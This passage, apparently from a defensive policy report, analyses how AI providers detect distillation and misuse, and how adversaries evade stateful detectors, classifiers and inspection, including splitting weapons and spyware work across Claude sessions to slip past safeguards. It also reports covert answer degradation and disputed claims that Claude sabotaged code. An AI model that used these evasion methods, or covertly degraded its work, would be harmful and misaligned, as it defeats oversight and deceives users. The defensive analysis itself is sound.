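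Each forced change also takes the operator time or money, even if only an hour's work. An operator who rebuilds an account network in a hurry may also make mistakes, such as reusing an old card or server. If the provider spends less to force a change than the operator spends to make it, the provider gains by repeating the exchange. AI may weaken this advantage where it can do the operator's work for almost nothing, which is more likely for rewriting prompts than for rebuilding accounts.

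### The case against relying on them

The main weakness of a signature is that a provider can write it only after seeing the misuse. A block after two hours can still stop a distiller from collecting most of the data, but it comes too late when a single answer does the harm. For that kind of misuse, the share of time an adversary has access hardly matters, and the provider needs a control that works on the first request.

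Signatures also become less accurate as they age, because abusers stop matching them while legitimate users continue to. A provider that never reviews its list will accumulate rules that catch only legitimate users.

Some observers, such as Uren (2026) in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, published a week after Anthropic accused Alibaba, doubt that blocking can succeed against distillation at all. OpenAI concluded from the July campaign that it needs several layers of defence that can adapt as attackers change their techniques, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?*. The record supports OpenAI's view better than the claim that blocking is useless, since Zhipu did abandon Fable. But Zhipu left because of a safeguard tied to the skills it wanted to copy, which it could not get around by changing an address or a prompt.

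A provider can reduce the harm from old signatures by giving each one an expiry date. When the date arrives, staff can check how many recent matches were abusive and stop blocking on the signature if too few were. They should still keep it for searches and silent monitoring, because an operator who sees that an old tool works again may go back to it, and the provider would then recognise it at once.

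## Detecting behaviour across requests and accounts

A signature stops working when the adversary changes the feature it records, so some detectors look for activity the adversary can't give up. A distiller, for example, needs a large set of useful answers, whichever accounts and wording it uses to collect them. But a provider can measure that need only indirectly, by comparing what it sees in the requests, and an adversary may find a way to meet the need while changing whatever the provider measures.

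### Query sequences before chatbots

Researchers first tried this approach on image classifiers, which face two kinds of attack that take many queries. In model extraction, an attacker trains a copy of the classifier on its answers. In the other, an attacker looks for an adversarial example, an image that the classifier mislabels because of a change too slight for a person to notice. An attacker who can't see inside the classifier has to find that change by trial and error. The sequence of queries can reveal an attack even when each image looks harmless on its own.

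Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, proposed a detector for extraction. It measures how far each new image is from the nearest earlier image that the same client sent and the classifier gave the same label. For ordinary clients, these distances roughly follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Extraction attacks generate artificial images at controlled distances from earlier ones, so a few distances turn up far too often. Once a client has sent about 100 images, PRADA checks the distances with the Shapiro-Wilk statistic:

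W = (Σ aᵢx₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

Here x₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest distance, x̄ is the average distance, and the constants aᵢ reflect how a normal sample of that size would be spaced. W is close to 1 for a normal distribution and lower for anything else, so PRADA raises an alarm when W falls below a threshold.

On a classifier of handwritten digits, PRADA caught two attacks with no false alarms, after 120 and 130 queries, soon after the attacks switched from natural to artificial images. On traffic signs, it missed one attack at the lower thresholds. The higher threshold that caught this attack also produced many false alarms on photographs of a single sign from an approaching car, which is the kind of sequence a self-driving car would send. Juuti and colleagues estimated that an attacker who knew the method could avoid it by sending at least three to ten times as many additional queries, depending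 on the attack.

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) describes a detector that looks for the trial and error behind adversarial examples. A neural network converts each image into a list of numbers, so that images that look alike get similar lists. The detector then computes the average distance from a new image to the 50 most similar images from the same account, and flags the new image if the average is too small. The researchers set the threshold to flag 0.1% of ordinary images.

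Two existing attacks still succeeded every time, but the first triggered an average of 288 detections and the second 6,377. If a provider closed an account at each detection and a new one cost $2, a single adversarial image would cost about $580 with the first attack and $12,750 with the second. When Chen and colleagues disguised the queries in several ways, the second attack still triggered at least 100 detections on average.

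That detector keeps a separate history for each account, which is a weakness if attackers can easily open new ones. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) instead compares each image with recent images from all customers. It hashes many small segments of an image and keeps a selection of the hashes as a fingerprint, so nearly identical images share most of their hashes. It detected most of the attacks within two to six queries, although the attacks needed thousands to succeed. When it rejected every query it detected, no attack succeeded, even if the attacker kept opening accounts.

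These results did not hold against attackers who adapted to the defences. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) tested four such defences, including Blacklight and the detector from Chen and colleagues. With adaptation, the best attacks went from almost no success to almost complete success on several sets of images. The attackers had learned from the defences' rejections and bans how similar queries could be without being detected. The attacks still succeeded at a high rate when Feng and colleagues modified the defences.

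An attacker does need related queries, as the original researchers argued, but they can be less similar than the detectors were designed to catch. A provider could lower the similarity required to flag a query, but this would also flag more honest users who send related images. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) derived upper bounds on how much such a defence can detect at a given false-positive rate in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*.

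### From images to prompts

Distillers usually want varied questions, because a thousand nearly identical ones teach a student model little. Varied questions lack much of what the image detectors measured. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) ran PRADA's original method on text prompts. It flagged 51.6% of honest users and 49.0% of attackers, which is about as accurate as random guessing.

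Their own detector compares whole batches of prompts. It converts each prompt into an embedding and computes the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures how much two batches differ:

MMD² = average similarity within batch X + average similarity within batch Y − 2 × average similarity between X and Y

If prompts in ordinary traffic have an average similarity of 0.3 to each other, a new batch of ordinary traffic would score 0.3 + 0.3 − 2 × 0.3 = 0. If a distiller's prompts have an average similarity of 0.5 to each other and 0.3 to ordinary prompts, they would score 0.3 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.2. The provider sets the alarm threshold by comparing batches of past ordinary traffic with each other, so it needs no examples of attacks.

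In tests on 14 combinations of attack and ordinary traffic, the detector flagged 0.3% of ordinary batches and every batch that came entirely from an attacker. It caught 93.7% of batches in which a tenth of the prompts were the attacker's, and 59% when the share was a twentieth. In a separate test with batches of 100 prompts instead of 1,500, it caught only about 1% of those in which a twentieth of the prompts were the attacker's, because five prompts hardly change the average.

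Liu and colleagues also tested an attacker who chose prompts closer to ordinary ones. In the hardest mixed batches, detection fell from 84% to 70%, but the accuracy of the copy the attacker trained on the answers also fell, from 76% to 67%.

The low false-positive rate may not hold on real traffic, however. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* reports an MMD test on months of real conversations with ChatGPT. The threshold was meant to give false alarms 1% of the time, but the actual rate was 11.6%. People's interests change from week to week, so a batch can differ from past traffic without any attacker. A provider therefore has to keep updating its sample of ordinary traffic, and distillers' prompts can get into that sample. If they make up 5% of it, the detector wrongly flags 63% of honest batches, according to Liu and colleagues.

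### Finding a group by what it asks

A distiller with 50 accounts can keep each account's prompts close to those of an ordinary user. In tests, *The Limits of Query Monitoring* found that detectors examining one account at a time caught at most 1% of campaigns that spread about 1,640 prompts a week across 50 such accounts.

The paper's best method looks for accounts whose prompt topics shift together. It first summarises how each account's topics differ from the previous four weeks of traffic. One account asking more maths questions than usual is unremarkable, but fifty apparently unrelated accounts all shifting in the same direction are suspicious. The method compares only the directions of the shifts, not their sizes. An operator who mixes ordinary prompts into every account makes each shift smaller but doesn't change its direction.

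The researcher fixed the method in advance and ran it on 17 later weeks of conversations. It caught every campaign built from a standard set of maths questions, and 50% to 57% of campaigns in which half the prompts were ordinary. False alarms occurred about 2% of the time, twice the intended rate.

These results come from small populations in which the campaign's accounts made up at least 14% of all accounts. When the share was 2.5% or lower, no detector in the paper was both sensitive and reliable. Fifty accounts among 100,000 would be 0.05%. The method probably wouldn't give a provider useful results across all its traffic, but the provider could run it on a smaller group that already looks suspicious for another reason, such as new accounts that share a hosting company.

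Clustering by content also works well with the identity data that investigators use to link accounts. For example, an investigator might start with a few accounts that share a payment card and use their prompts to look for others that don't share it. When the method started from 30% of the accounts in a campaign, it recovered 96% to 100% of the total. However, the test assumed that the provider knew the campaign's size, which made the task easier.

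Hiding has a cost for the distiller as well. Suppose that a share p of ordinary prompts are useful for training, and that the provider knows which accounts to watch. Over n prompts, an operator who wants to stay hidden can send the np useful prompts that ordinary users would send anyway, plus about

√(2p(1 − p) n ln(1/α))

more, where α is the false-alarm rate the provider accepts. The paper's measured value of p for maths was 1.48%. With 1,640 prompts a week for twelve weeks and α = 1%, the operator gets about 291 useful prompts at the ordinary rate and only 51 extra. Because of the square root, quadrupling the number of prompts merely doubles the extra.

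To measure how much an operator would lose by disguising a campaign, the researcher trained a student model on the data from each campaign. Campaigns that escaped every detector produced at most 42% of the improvement that an undisguised campaign did. The experiment used one very small student model and one maths test, so the percentage may not apply to a large laboratory. A student that already had the skill and only needed to learn the answer format lost nothing when the prompts were disguised.

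The method's most serious weakness is that it can miss campaigns that grow gradually. Detection fell from 98% to 32% when a campaign built up slowly during the weeks the detector was using to learn what was normal. The paper advises providers to keep fixed copies of older reference data alongside the updated data, so that staff can notice when the threshold drifts.

### A cheap screen and a stronger check

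Group statistics can suggest that accounts are working together, but they don't show what any request is for. A behavioural classifier analyses the text itself, but running a good one on all traffic takes a lot of computing power. Anthropic found this with a classifier for jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards. Giving the classifier both the question and the answer more than halved the number of successful jailbreaks in tests with human attackers, but increased the computing power needed by 50%.

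The company then split the work into two stages. A classifier that needs little computation screens every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a more accurate one that needs more. The first stage can raise false alarms fairly often because they lead to a second check, not a refusal. In the current version, the first stage is a probe, a small classifier that reads the numbers Claude computes internally while it processes the text. Since Claude computes these numbers anyway, the whole system adds only about 1% to the total computation, according to Anthropic.

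To see where the saving comes from, suppose a provider handles 10 million honest exchanges a day. The first stage uses one unit of compute per exchange and flags 5% of them. The second stage uses 50 units per exchange and confirms the flag on 1% of the exchanges it receives.

| | Strong classifier on everything | Two stages |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges the strong classifier reads | 10 million | 500,000 |
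| Total cost in units | 500 million | 35 million |
| Honest exchanges blocked | Depends on its accuracy across all traffic | 5,000 (0.05%) |

The drawback is that the second stage can't catch misuse that the first one misses. If each stage catches 95% of the misuse that reaches it, the system catches about 90%. A provider therefore needs to set a low threshold for flagging in the first stage. An adversary who learns to evade the first classifier doesn't have to evade the second, more compute-intensive one.

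In October 2026, Anthropic announced a two-stage classifier against distillation, which blocks attempts to extract Claude's reasoning. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* reports that it covers both direct and indirect requests for the full reasoning, and that Anthropic had people inside and outside the company try to get past it, then fixed the gaps they found. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic puts the false-positive rate below 0.1% and calls the system roughly as robust as the safeguards that stop Claude from helping to build biological weapons.

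The classifier targets behaviour that is harder to change than the wording a prompt signature matches. A distiller can ask for the reasoning in many ways, but the request has to get Claude to write it out in some form. A distiller who gives up on the reasoning can still collect final answers, which are less valuable for training. Honest users sometimes make similar requests, such as a teacher who wants every step of a proof or a developer who asks why an agent deleted a file. The 0.1% figure covers honest use that the classifier mistakes for extraction, not extraction attempts that it misses.

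### Work split across conversations

Even an accurate classifier can fail if it sees only one conversation. Anthropic describes an Iranian operator, GTG-30006, who used free Claude accounts across 16 single-person organisations to develop spyware and phishing pages. Claude refused nine out of ten requests that were openly malicious. The safeguards worked less consistently when the operator split the project into ordinary-looking web development tasks and spread them over later, smaller sessions.

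GTG-87001, a group in northern Yemen, also split its work across sessions so that no single session revealed the full purpose. It used Claude Code to develop guidance software for rockets and missiles, and hid what the software was for. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why.

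To catch such projects, a provider has to keep context across conversations. It could store a short summary of each account's work or a running score of the evidence. Suppose a request to tune a control system is twice as common among weapons developers as among other customers. One such request is very weak evidence, but ten independent pieces of evidence of that strength multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If one in 100,000 accounts belonged to a weapons developer, the odds that this account did would rise to about one in 100, which would justify a review by staff but not a ban.

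The evidence is rarely independent, though. An honest drone company would send the same ten requests, because they all belong to one ordinary engineering project. The score is more informative when it includes evidence that an honest company would rarely produce, such as an attempt to hide the product's purpose.

Accumulated evidence also takes time. *The Limits of Query Monitoring* gives the average wait for the best possible test as about

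ln(1/α) / D

weeks, where D measures how differently the weekly scores behave with and without a campaign. For α = 1% and D = 0.5, the wait is about nine weeks. An operator who imitates ordinary users well enough to halve D extends it to 18 weeks. Imitation delays detection but doesn't prevent it as long as some difference remains. A delay of 18 weeks may still be enough for a distiller to finish.

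Some misuse consists entirely of requests that are harmless on their own. OpenAI points out that its models help with a lot of ordinary coding and defensive security work, and that a second model trained on many of those answers may learn skills that also apply to attacks. A classifier that looks for dangerous content would correctly pass each answer, so the provider has to recognise that someone is collecting them.

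### Training on variations of an attack

A classifier also has to keep up with new techniques. In 2024, Peng and colleagues proposed a method called rapid response, in which a language model writes many variations of a few attacks the provider has observed. The provider then trains a detector on those variations. The aim is to block later versions the provider has never seen, including ones that a written rule would miss.

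In the model of blocking and replacement, rapid response lengthens R, the time to prepare a replacement. If the detector already covers most rewordings of a prompt, the operator has to find a different technique. Rapid response does less to shorten D, the time before the block, because someone still has to notice an example of the attack.

The variations must also include harmless prompts that resemble the attack. Without them, the detector might learn to flag a topic instead of a technique. If every training example of a jailbreak is about chemistry, for instance, the detector may start blocking students' chemistry questions.

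Anthropic now follows a similar cycle, though with larger investigations. For example, it launched new classifiers for explosives and weapons development after investigating several weapons projects. Failed attempts to extract Claude's reasoning, such as the thousands that one laboratory sent, can also serve as training examples.

### Counting flags per account

A provider can act on a single flag or wait until an account has several. Waiting greatly reduces the number of random mistakes. Suppose that a classifier has a false-positive rate of 0.1% and an honest account makes 100 requests. If errors are independent, the chance of three or more flags is

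1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ − 100(0.001)(0.999⁹⁹) − 4,950(0.001²)(0.999⁹⁸) ≈ 0.015%.

The three subtracted terms are the chances of no flags, one flag and two flags. Among a million honest accounts, about 95,000 would get at least one flag, but about 150 would get at least three.

Counting flags per account also makes a weak classifier useful. If the classifier catches only 5% of an abuser's requests, an account that sends 100 of them has an 88% chance of being flagged at least three times.

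However, errors are not independent for toxicologists, security testers and others whose work repeatedly triggers the same detector. Suppose that 1,000 of the million honest accounts belong to such specialists and the classifier wrongly flags 5% of their requests. The overall false-positive rate can still be 0.1% if the rate for everyone else is slightly below that. About 880 specialists would then collect three flags, compared with about 130 of the other 999,000 customers. The total is nearly seven times what the calculation assuming independence predicts, and almost nine in ten of the people affected are specialists.

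A higher threshold wouldn't separate these specialists from abusers whom the classifier flags at the same 5% rate. The provider needs other information, such as what the customer's organisation does. It could also measure false positives separately for medicine, security and other fields, since an average across all customers hides the problem.

A coding agent can also cause repeated false flags, because it resends much of the same material at each step. If the classifier wrongly flags one file, it may flag every request that includes that file. To avoid counting one error many times, a provider can count flagged conversations or distinct pieces of text instead of requests.

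An operator can spread requests over many accounts, so a provider may have to count flags across a group of linked accounts rather than for each account. A group of 1,000 honest accounts that each send 100 requests would collect about 100 false flags, so three flags would not be evidence of misuse. The threshold for a group therefore has to be higher than the number of flags that honest traffic of the same volume would normally produce.

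### When the requests look the same

All these methods need some difference between misuse and honest use. *The Limits of Query Monitoring* states the problem formally. Suppose that an honest group that behaves exactly like a campaign appears in a share π of weeks, and that the provider accepts false alarms in a share α. No test based on the requests can then catch the campaign more often than

α / π.

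If such an honest group appears in 20% of weeks and the provider accepts false alarms in 1%, the limit is 5%.

The paper describes relays as the hardest case for this reason. Moonshot forwarded real questions from its own customers to Claude, and a relay that passed on a representative sample of such questions could look the same as ordinary traffic. The researcher didn't test this. An account that mixes many people's conversations might still be recognisable because its topics change abruptly.

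The fake dating apps, which Anthropic calls GTG-15001, come close to the same limit with far more traffic. A classifier that labelled each of their conversations romantic role-play would have been right every time. Carrying context from one conversation to the next would have shown the same character talking to the same user, as in any companion app. Clustering would have found thousands of conversations with similar instructions, but an honest app produces these too, because it sends its instructions with every request.

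The fraud was in what the apps told their users. Honest companion apps operate every week, so if their requests looked the same, π would be 1 and no test of the requests could flag the fake apps at a higher rate than the honest ones. To tell them apart, an investigator would need evidence from outside the requests. For example, they could install the app and check whether it told users they were talking to software.

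## Randomising and changing the defence

A detector that always behaves the same way is easy for adversaries to study. A provider can make this harder by randomising or changing its defences. Each technique for doing so withholds different information from the adversary and has a different drawback, though people often group several of them together as "unpredictability".

| Technique | What the provider does | What the adversary can't know | Main drawback |
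|---|---|---|---|
| Random inspection | Examines a random share of requests closely | Which requests are safe to send | Misuse in the other requests goes through |
| Random thresholds | Varies the score at which a classifier blocks a request | How far it can go without a block | Borderline requests get inconsistent treatment |
| Scheduled change | Replaces or rotates its detectors | How long a successful method will keep working | Every change needs testing |
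| Delayed or batched enforcement | Bans accounts some time after the misuse | Which act led to the ban | Misuse continues in the meantime |

### Random inspection as a game

A close examination of a request may need a powerful classifier, a comparison with other accounts or a member of staff, so a provider can't always afford one for every request. Suppose that it examines each request with probability p, always recognises misuse when it looks, and then closes the account. An abusive request that escapes inspection gains the operator g, the value of the answer minus the price of its tokens. One that the provider inspects costs the operator L, which is everything lost with the account. On average, each abusive request earns

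(1 − p)g − pL.

This is negative, so misuse stops paying, when

p > g / (g + L).

With g = $0.05 and L = $20, the threshold is 0.25%. At that rate, an account makes about 400 abusive exchanges before an inspection. These earn the operator $20, which equals the cost of losing the account.

| Situation | Loss per caught account (L) | Inspection rate above which misuse stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| One catch exposes 50 linked accounts worth $2 each | $100 | 0.05% |
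| Account that required a paid identity check | $20 | 0.25% |
| Cheap account | $1 | 4.8% |
| Stolen key that cost the thief nothing | $0 | 100% |

Random inspection therefore works only if losing an account is expensive. A provider can raise L by making accounts more expensive to open or by tracing a caught account to others in the same network. The February campaigns made about 670 exchanges per account, worth about $33 at five cents each. The operators would have lost money only if losing each account cost them more than that, and they could evidently afford replacements.

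The threshold also rises with the value of the answer. If someone would pay $10,000 for one dangerous answer about biology and loses a $20 account when caught, the provider has to inspect 99.8% of such requests, which in practice means all of them.

For lower-value misuse, examining a sample of requests uses less computing power and raises fewer false alarms than examining all of them. A provider that examines 0.25% of 10 million honest requests a day looks at 25,000. If the examination wrongly flags 0.1% of them, it raises 25 false alarms a day, compared with 10,000 if the provider examines everything. However, the provider has to sample more requests if its examination misses some misuse, and twice as many if it misses half.

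Random sampling can also cover a gap in two-stage classifiers, where the stronger classifier never checks what the first one misses. In the earlier example, the first stage passed 9.5 million exchanges a day without a second check. Sending a random 0.25% of those to the stronger classifier would increase the system's computation by about 3%. An operator who had learned to evade the first stage would still run some risk of detection on every request, and the provider could estimate how much misuse the first stage misses.

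### Announcing the odds

Security researchers have studied a similar problem at airports and ports, where guards can't watch every entrance. In a Stackelberg game, the defender commits to a strategy first, and the attacker observes it before choosing a target. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) explains that the usual solution is for the defender to randomise in the way that works best against an attacker who knows the odds. The attacker may know that guards check one entrance on 30% of days and another on 70%, but not which they will check today.

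*Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) lists several systems that put this into practice. Los Angeles International Airport has used one called ARMOR since 2007 to randomise road checkpoints and dog patrol routes. Others schedule US air marshals and Coast Guard patrols. The US had used some of these systems for years before researchers properly evaluated one in the field.

Since the solution already assumes that the attacker knows the odds, the defender can publish them. *Randomization to Reduce Terror Threats at Large Venues* (2025) describes strategies from a research centre at the University of Southern California in which the policy must be random and announced. A model provider could similarly say that it closely examines at least 1% of requests from new accounts. A secret rate would deter only operators who guessed that it was high. An operator who read the announced rate might decide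 that the misuse wasn't worth the risk, and still wouldn't know which requests the provider would examine.

Unlike an airport attacker, who risks prison or death and may get only one attempt, a distiller risks losing an account and can make millions of attempts. The usual solution assumes that an attacker who is indifferent between two options will choose the one the defender prefers. *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* (2018) warns that this assumption can make the defender much too optimistic. A provider should therefore inspect well above the calculated threshold, especially since it can only guess at g and L. If an answer is worth 50 cents to the operator instead of five cents, the threshold for a $20 account rises from 0.25% to 2.4%.

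These studies of physical security support the logic of random inspection, but they don't measure how much misuse it would prevent at a model API.

### Random thresholds

Suppose a classifier gives each request a risk score from 0 to 1 and blocks anything above 0.8. An operator who discovers the limit can keep every request at 0.79. If the provider instead draws a new threshold between 0.7 and 0.9 for each request, with every value equally likely, it will block a request at 0.79 in 45% of cases. To be safe, the operator has to stay below 0.7, which may mean asking for less useful material.

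The random threshold hurts honest users whose requests score near the limit. A harmless request scoring 0.75 always went through under the fixed threshold but is now blocked a quarter of the time. Misuse scoring 0.85, which was always blocked, now gets through a quarter of the time.

Drawing a new threshold for every request also lets an operator succeed by retrying. An operator who sends the request at 0.79 three times has a 91% chance of at least one success. The provider can prevent this by drawing one threshold for each account and keeping it for a week, but the operator then has a week to find it and adapt. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) analyses a similar case, in which the defender draws a classifier at random and the adversary sees it before responding, so the adversary can adapt to the actual classifier instead of to the odds. Both problems shrink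 if each blocked attempt puts the account at risk.

Yevgeniy Vorobeychik and Bo Li studied in 2014 how much a defender should randomise when an adversary tries to work out its classifier. According to *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017), they found that the best policy tends to be one of two extremes. Against targeted attacks, the defender should choose among its classifiers with equal probability, even if some are less accurate. Against indiscriminate attacks, it should not randomise at all. The result is theoretical, and a provider faces both kinds of attack at once, but it suggests that a little randomness is not always a sensible compromise.

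### Averaging the noise away

Repeated observation can undo a random defence. Someone who tosses a biased coin often enough will learn its bias, however unpredictable each toss is.

An attacker who can see inside an image classifier usually calculates its gradient, which shows how to change an image to push the classifier towards a wrong answer. Some defences against these altered images, known as adversarial examples, added randomness so that the gradient differed each time and the usual attacks failed. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading conference and found that seven relied on hiding or distorting the gradient. Randomness was one of three ways in which defences did this, and an attacker could get around it by averaging the gradient over many calculations.

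Checking for this problem then became a requirement for new random defences, according to *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022). But Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) showed in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defence could pass a popular five-point checklist for it and still appear strong because its gradient was obscured.

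The attackers in this research could sample a classifier as often as they liked, at no risk. At a model API, each observation costs money and may get an account banned. An attacker has to be caught roughly 100 times to estimate an inspection rate to within about 10%, because the relative error is about 1/√k after k catches. Losing 100 accounts costs $2,000 if each is worth $20, or $100 if each is worth $1. For the laboratory that tried 12,000 ways to extract Claude's reasoning, losing a $2 account on each attempt would have raised the estimated bill from $600 to $24,600.

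Such costs could stop a hobbyist, but probably not a company. At five cents each, the 16 million exchanges in the February campaigns would come to $800,000. The image attackers Feng and colleagues studied also learned from rejections and bans, so the risk of losing accounts doesn't by itself prevent an adversary from learning.

How much an adversary gains by averaging depends on the technique. If the provider inspects at random, averaging reveals only the odds of inspection. The provider could have announced these anyway, since misuse still isn't worthwhile if the rate is high enough. If the provider randomises its thresholds, averaging reveals the range they fall in, and the adversary can then work just below it. Averaging is most damaging when the provider adds random noise to its answers, because an adversary who asks the same question several times may recover the original answer.

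### Changing detectors on a schedule

A provider can also limit how long an adversary's knowledge stays useful by changing its detectors regularly, which security engineers call moving-target defence. Suppose an adversary needs three days of testing to find prompts that get past a detector, and the provider changes the detector every seven days. The adversary can then collect answers for four days in seven, or 57% of the time. If the provider changes the detector every three days, the adversary never finishes testing in time to collect any answers. But if AI agents cut the testing to two hours, the adversary has access 97% of the time even when the detector changes every three days.

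Rotating a fixed set of detectors is less effective than adding new ones. Suppose a provider has three detectors, each of which misses 20% of the prompts an operator might try and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest requests. If their errors are independent, running all three at once lets through only 0.8% of the operator's prompts, but wrongly flags almost 0.3% of honest requests. Rotating them keeps the false-positive rate at 0.1%, but a prompt that gets past the current detector works until the next change, and a prompt that gets past all three works throughout the rotation. Rotation therefore makes sense mainly when the provider lacks the computing power to run all the detectors at once or can't accept the extra false alarms.

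Frequent changes can also harm honest users. In April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code to make the model less wordy, and broader tests later showed that this had lowered quality by 3%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*. Anthropic then promised wider tests of every such instruction and more gradual releases of changes that might affect the model's intelligence. A provider that was as careful with every new detector would struggle to replace its detectors every few days.

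Michael Kratsios argued in an April memo that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time as countermeasures improve, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A company that depends on copying needs continued access to newer models, but a later change in the defence can't remove what its own model has already learned.

### Delaying the ban

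An immediate ban gives the operator useful feedback. If 20 accounts each try a different technique and the provider closes 15 of them within minutes, the operator knows which five techniques to keep. If the provider waits and closes all 20 on the same day, the operator learns only that at least one of them exposed the group. The delay should vary, because an operator who knows that bans always come after seven days can check what each account did a week earlier.

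Under the earlier model of blocking and replacement, delaying a ban can give the operator much more access. If the provider bans an account after two hours and the operator replaces it in one, the operator has access 67% of the time. Waiting another week raises the time to block from 2 hours to 170. To keep the operator's access at 67%, the delay would have to make replacement take 85 hours instead of one. That might happen if the operator has to work out which technique failed, but not if the operator can simply buy another account, which takes equally long whether or not the reason for the ban is clear.

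Waiting is more promising when it lets the provider find the operator's spare accounts. If Anthropic had found both of Alibaba's account pools before banning the first, it could have banned them together. But Alibaba made nearly 3 million exchanges on its busiest day, so waiting a week at that rate would have given it about 20 million more. The delay would have been worthwhile only if banning both pools together had kept Alibaba out for considerably longer than a week.

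A provider cannot justify waiting when the misuse involves a stolen key or a biological weapon, but it can block those requests at once and still delay bans for distillation.

Delays also confuse customers whom the provider bans by mistake. Someone who loses an account nine days after an unusual batch of work is unlikely to guess the cause, which makes an appeal harder to write. Anthropic and OpenAI have published the number of accounts and exchanges in several of the 2026 campaigns, but those figures don't compare operators banned at once with operators banned later, so they can't show whether a delay reduces total misuse.

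### Secretly worse answers

A provider can keep answering a suspected distiller but make the answers less useful as training data. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend this as one of three immediate actions for American AI companies. According to Help Net Security's summary of the advice, *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), providers can limit the depth of the reasoning, vary the style, reach correct answers by different routes, or send suspected operators to a weaker model without telling them. The agencies want providers to tell AI safety researchers and outside evaluators when the model changes.

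Secrecy matters because a distiller that learns about the switch can move to another account or provider, as SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains. A distiller that doesn't notice may spend money on poor data and train a worse model on it, damage that a ban can't do.

However, the operators' systems for checking answer quality, which the same agencies describe, could reveal the change. Suppose a model normally answers 90% of a set of test questions correctly. If the provider's changes reduce that to 80%, the operator needs about 70 questions to have an 80% chance of noticing, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the changes reduce it only to 87%, the operator needs about 670 questions for the same odds, which would still cost less than $40 at five cents each. Smaller changes take longer to detect, but they also do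 less to spoil the data.

An ordinary customer is much less likely to run such tests. In March and April 2026, three changes by Anthropic unintentionally made Claude Code worse. Many users complained, but the decline was at first hard to tell from normal variation, according to The Decoder, and Anthropic took until 20 April to fix everything. Covert degradation could therefore mislead honest customers for weeks, even if a well-organised distiller discovered it in an afternoon.

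The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects that every false positive leaves a customer with worse answers and no way to know. The 10,000 false alarms a day in the earlier example would become 10,000 secretly degraded answers. Some could be about medicine or engineering, where a worse answer can do harm. Complaints from blocked customers help a provider find faulty rules, but customers who don't know their answers were degraded won't appeal, so the provider would also find it harder to correct its mistakes.

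The harm to a wrongly flagged customer depends on what the provider changes. If the provider varies only the style of an answer or the steps leading to it, the customer still gets a correct answer. Switching to a weaker model gives the customer more errors, and deliberately false content would be worse still. The mildest changes are therefore the easiest to justify, but they may do the least to hinder a distiller who mainly wants correct answers.

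The agencies also suggest differential privacy, which adds controlled random noise to outputs. Its protection weakens with each answer because a collector can average out the noise, so a provider has to add more noise or limit the number of answers. Help Net Security notes that stronger protection can make the model less accurate, and that providers can combine a weaker version with rate limits.

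### The hidden limits on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic tried a form of covert degradation when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It wanted to avoid helping other companies speed up the development of frontier models, not to prevent distillation. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes the original system card, the document that describes the model's safety tests. In it, Anthropic said it would limit Claude's effectiveness on requests about subjects such as large-scale training systems and chip design, without showing this to the user. The methods included changing the prompt and adjusting the model's internal calculations. Anthropic expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Fable's safeguards against distillation, cyberattacks and biological misuse were visible from the start.

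Researchers objected within hours, many of them people who normally agree with Anthropic about safety. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Nathan Lambert, an open-model developer, who called it "appalling" to lose access in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly.

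Anthropic apologised and made the limits visible. According to Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026), a flagged request in the Claude apps now goes to an Opus model, and the user receives a notice. On the API, Anthropic blocks a flagged request by default and returns a reason.

Anthropic explained, in a statement Willison also quotes, that adversaries can probe visible safeguards, so these have to be robust, which takes time. It said it could target invisible safeguards more narrowly and release them quickly with very few false positives. After the change, it warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Secrecy may thus have spared some honest users from a mistaken block, but those who were affected had no way to find out. Anthropic decided that this had been the wrong trade-off. Its statements don't include error rates for the two versions, so outsiders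 can't check how large the difference was.

Anthropic withdrew the covert limits almost immediately, so it's unclear whether they would have worked. But the episode shows how publicity can make honest users suspicious. SecureWorld likewise says the agencies' advisory may lead heavy users to wonder whether a provider is secretly degrading their answers.

*Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that developers accused Claude in November of sabotaging their machine-learning work, which Anthropic disputes. One developer had built two image models, one with help from Claude and the other with help from Google's Gemini, and the Claude version performed far worse. The head of a dating company asked a Gemini model to check his code for sabotage by Claude, and it reported finding some. Neither case is good evidence of a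 hidden policy, because coding agents make serious mistakes without one, and a model told to look for sabotage may mistake ordinary errors for it. But Anthropic's denial was harder to believe than it would have been before June, and its users could not check it themselves.

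## Choosing what to do once misuse is detected

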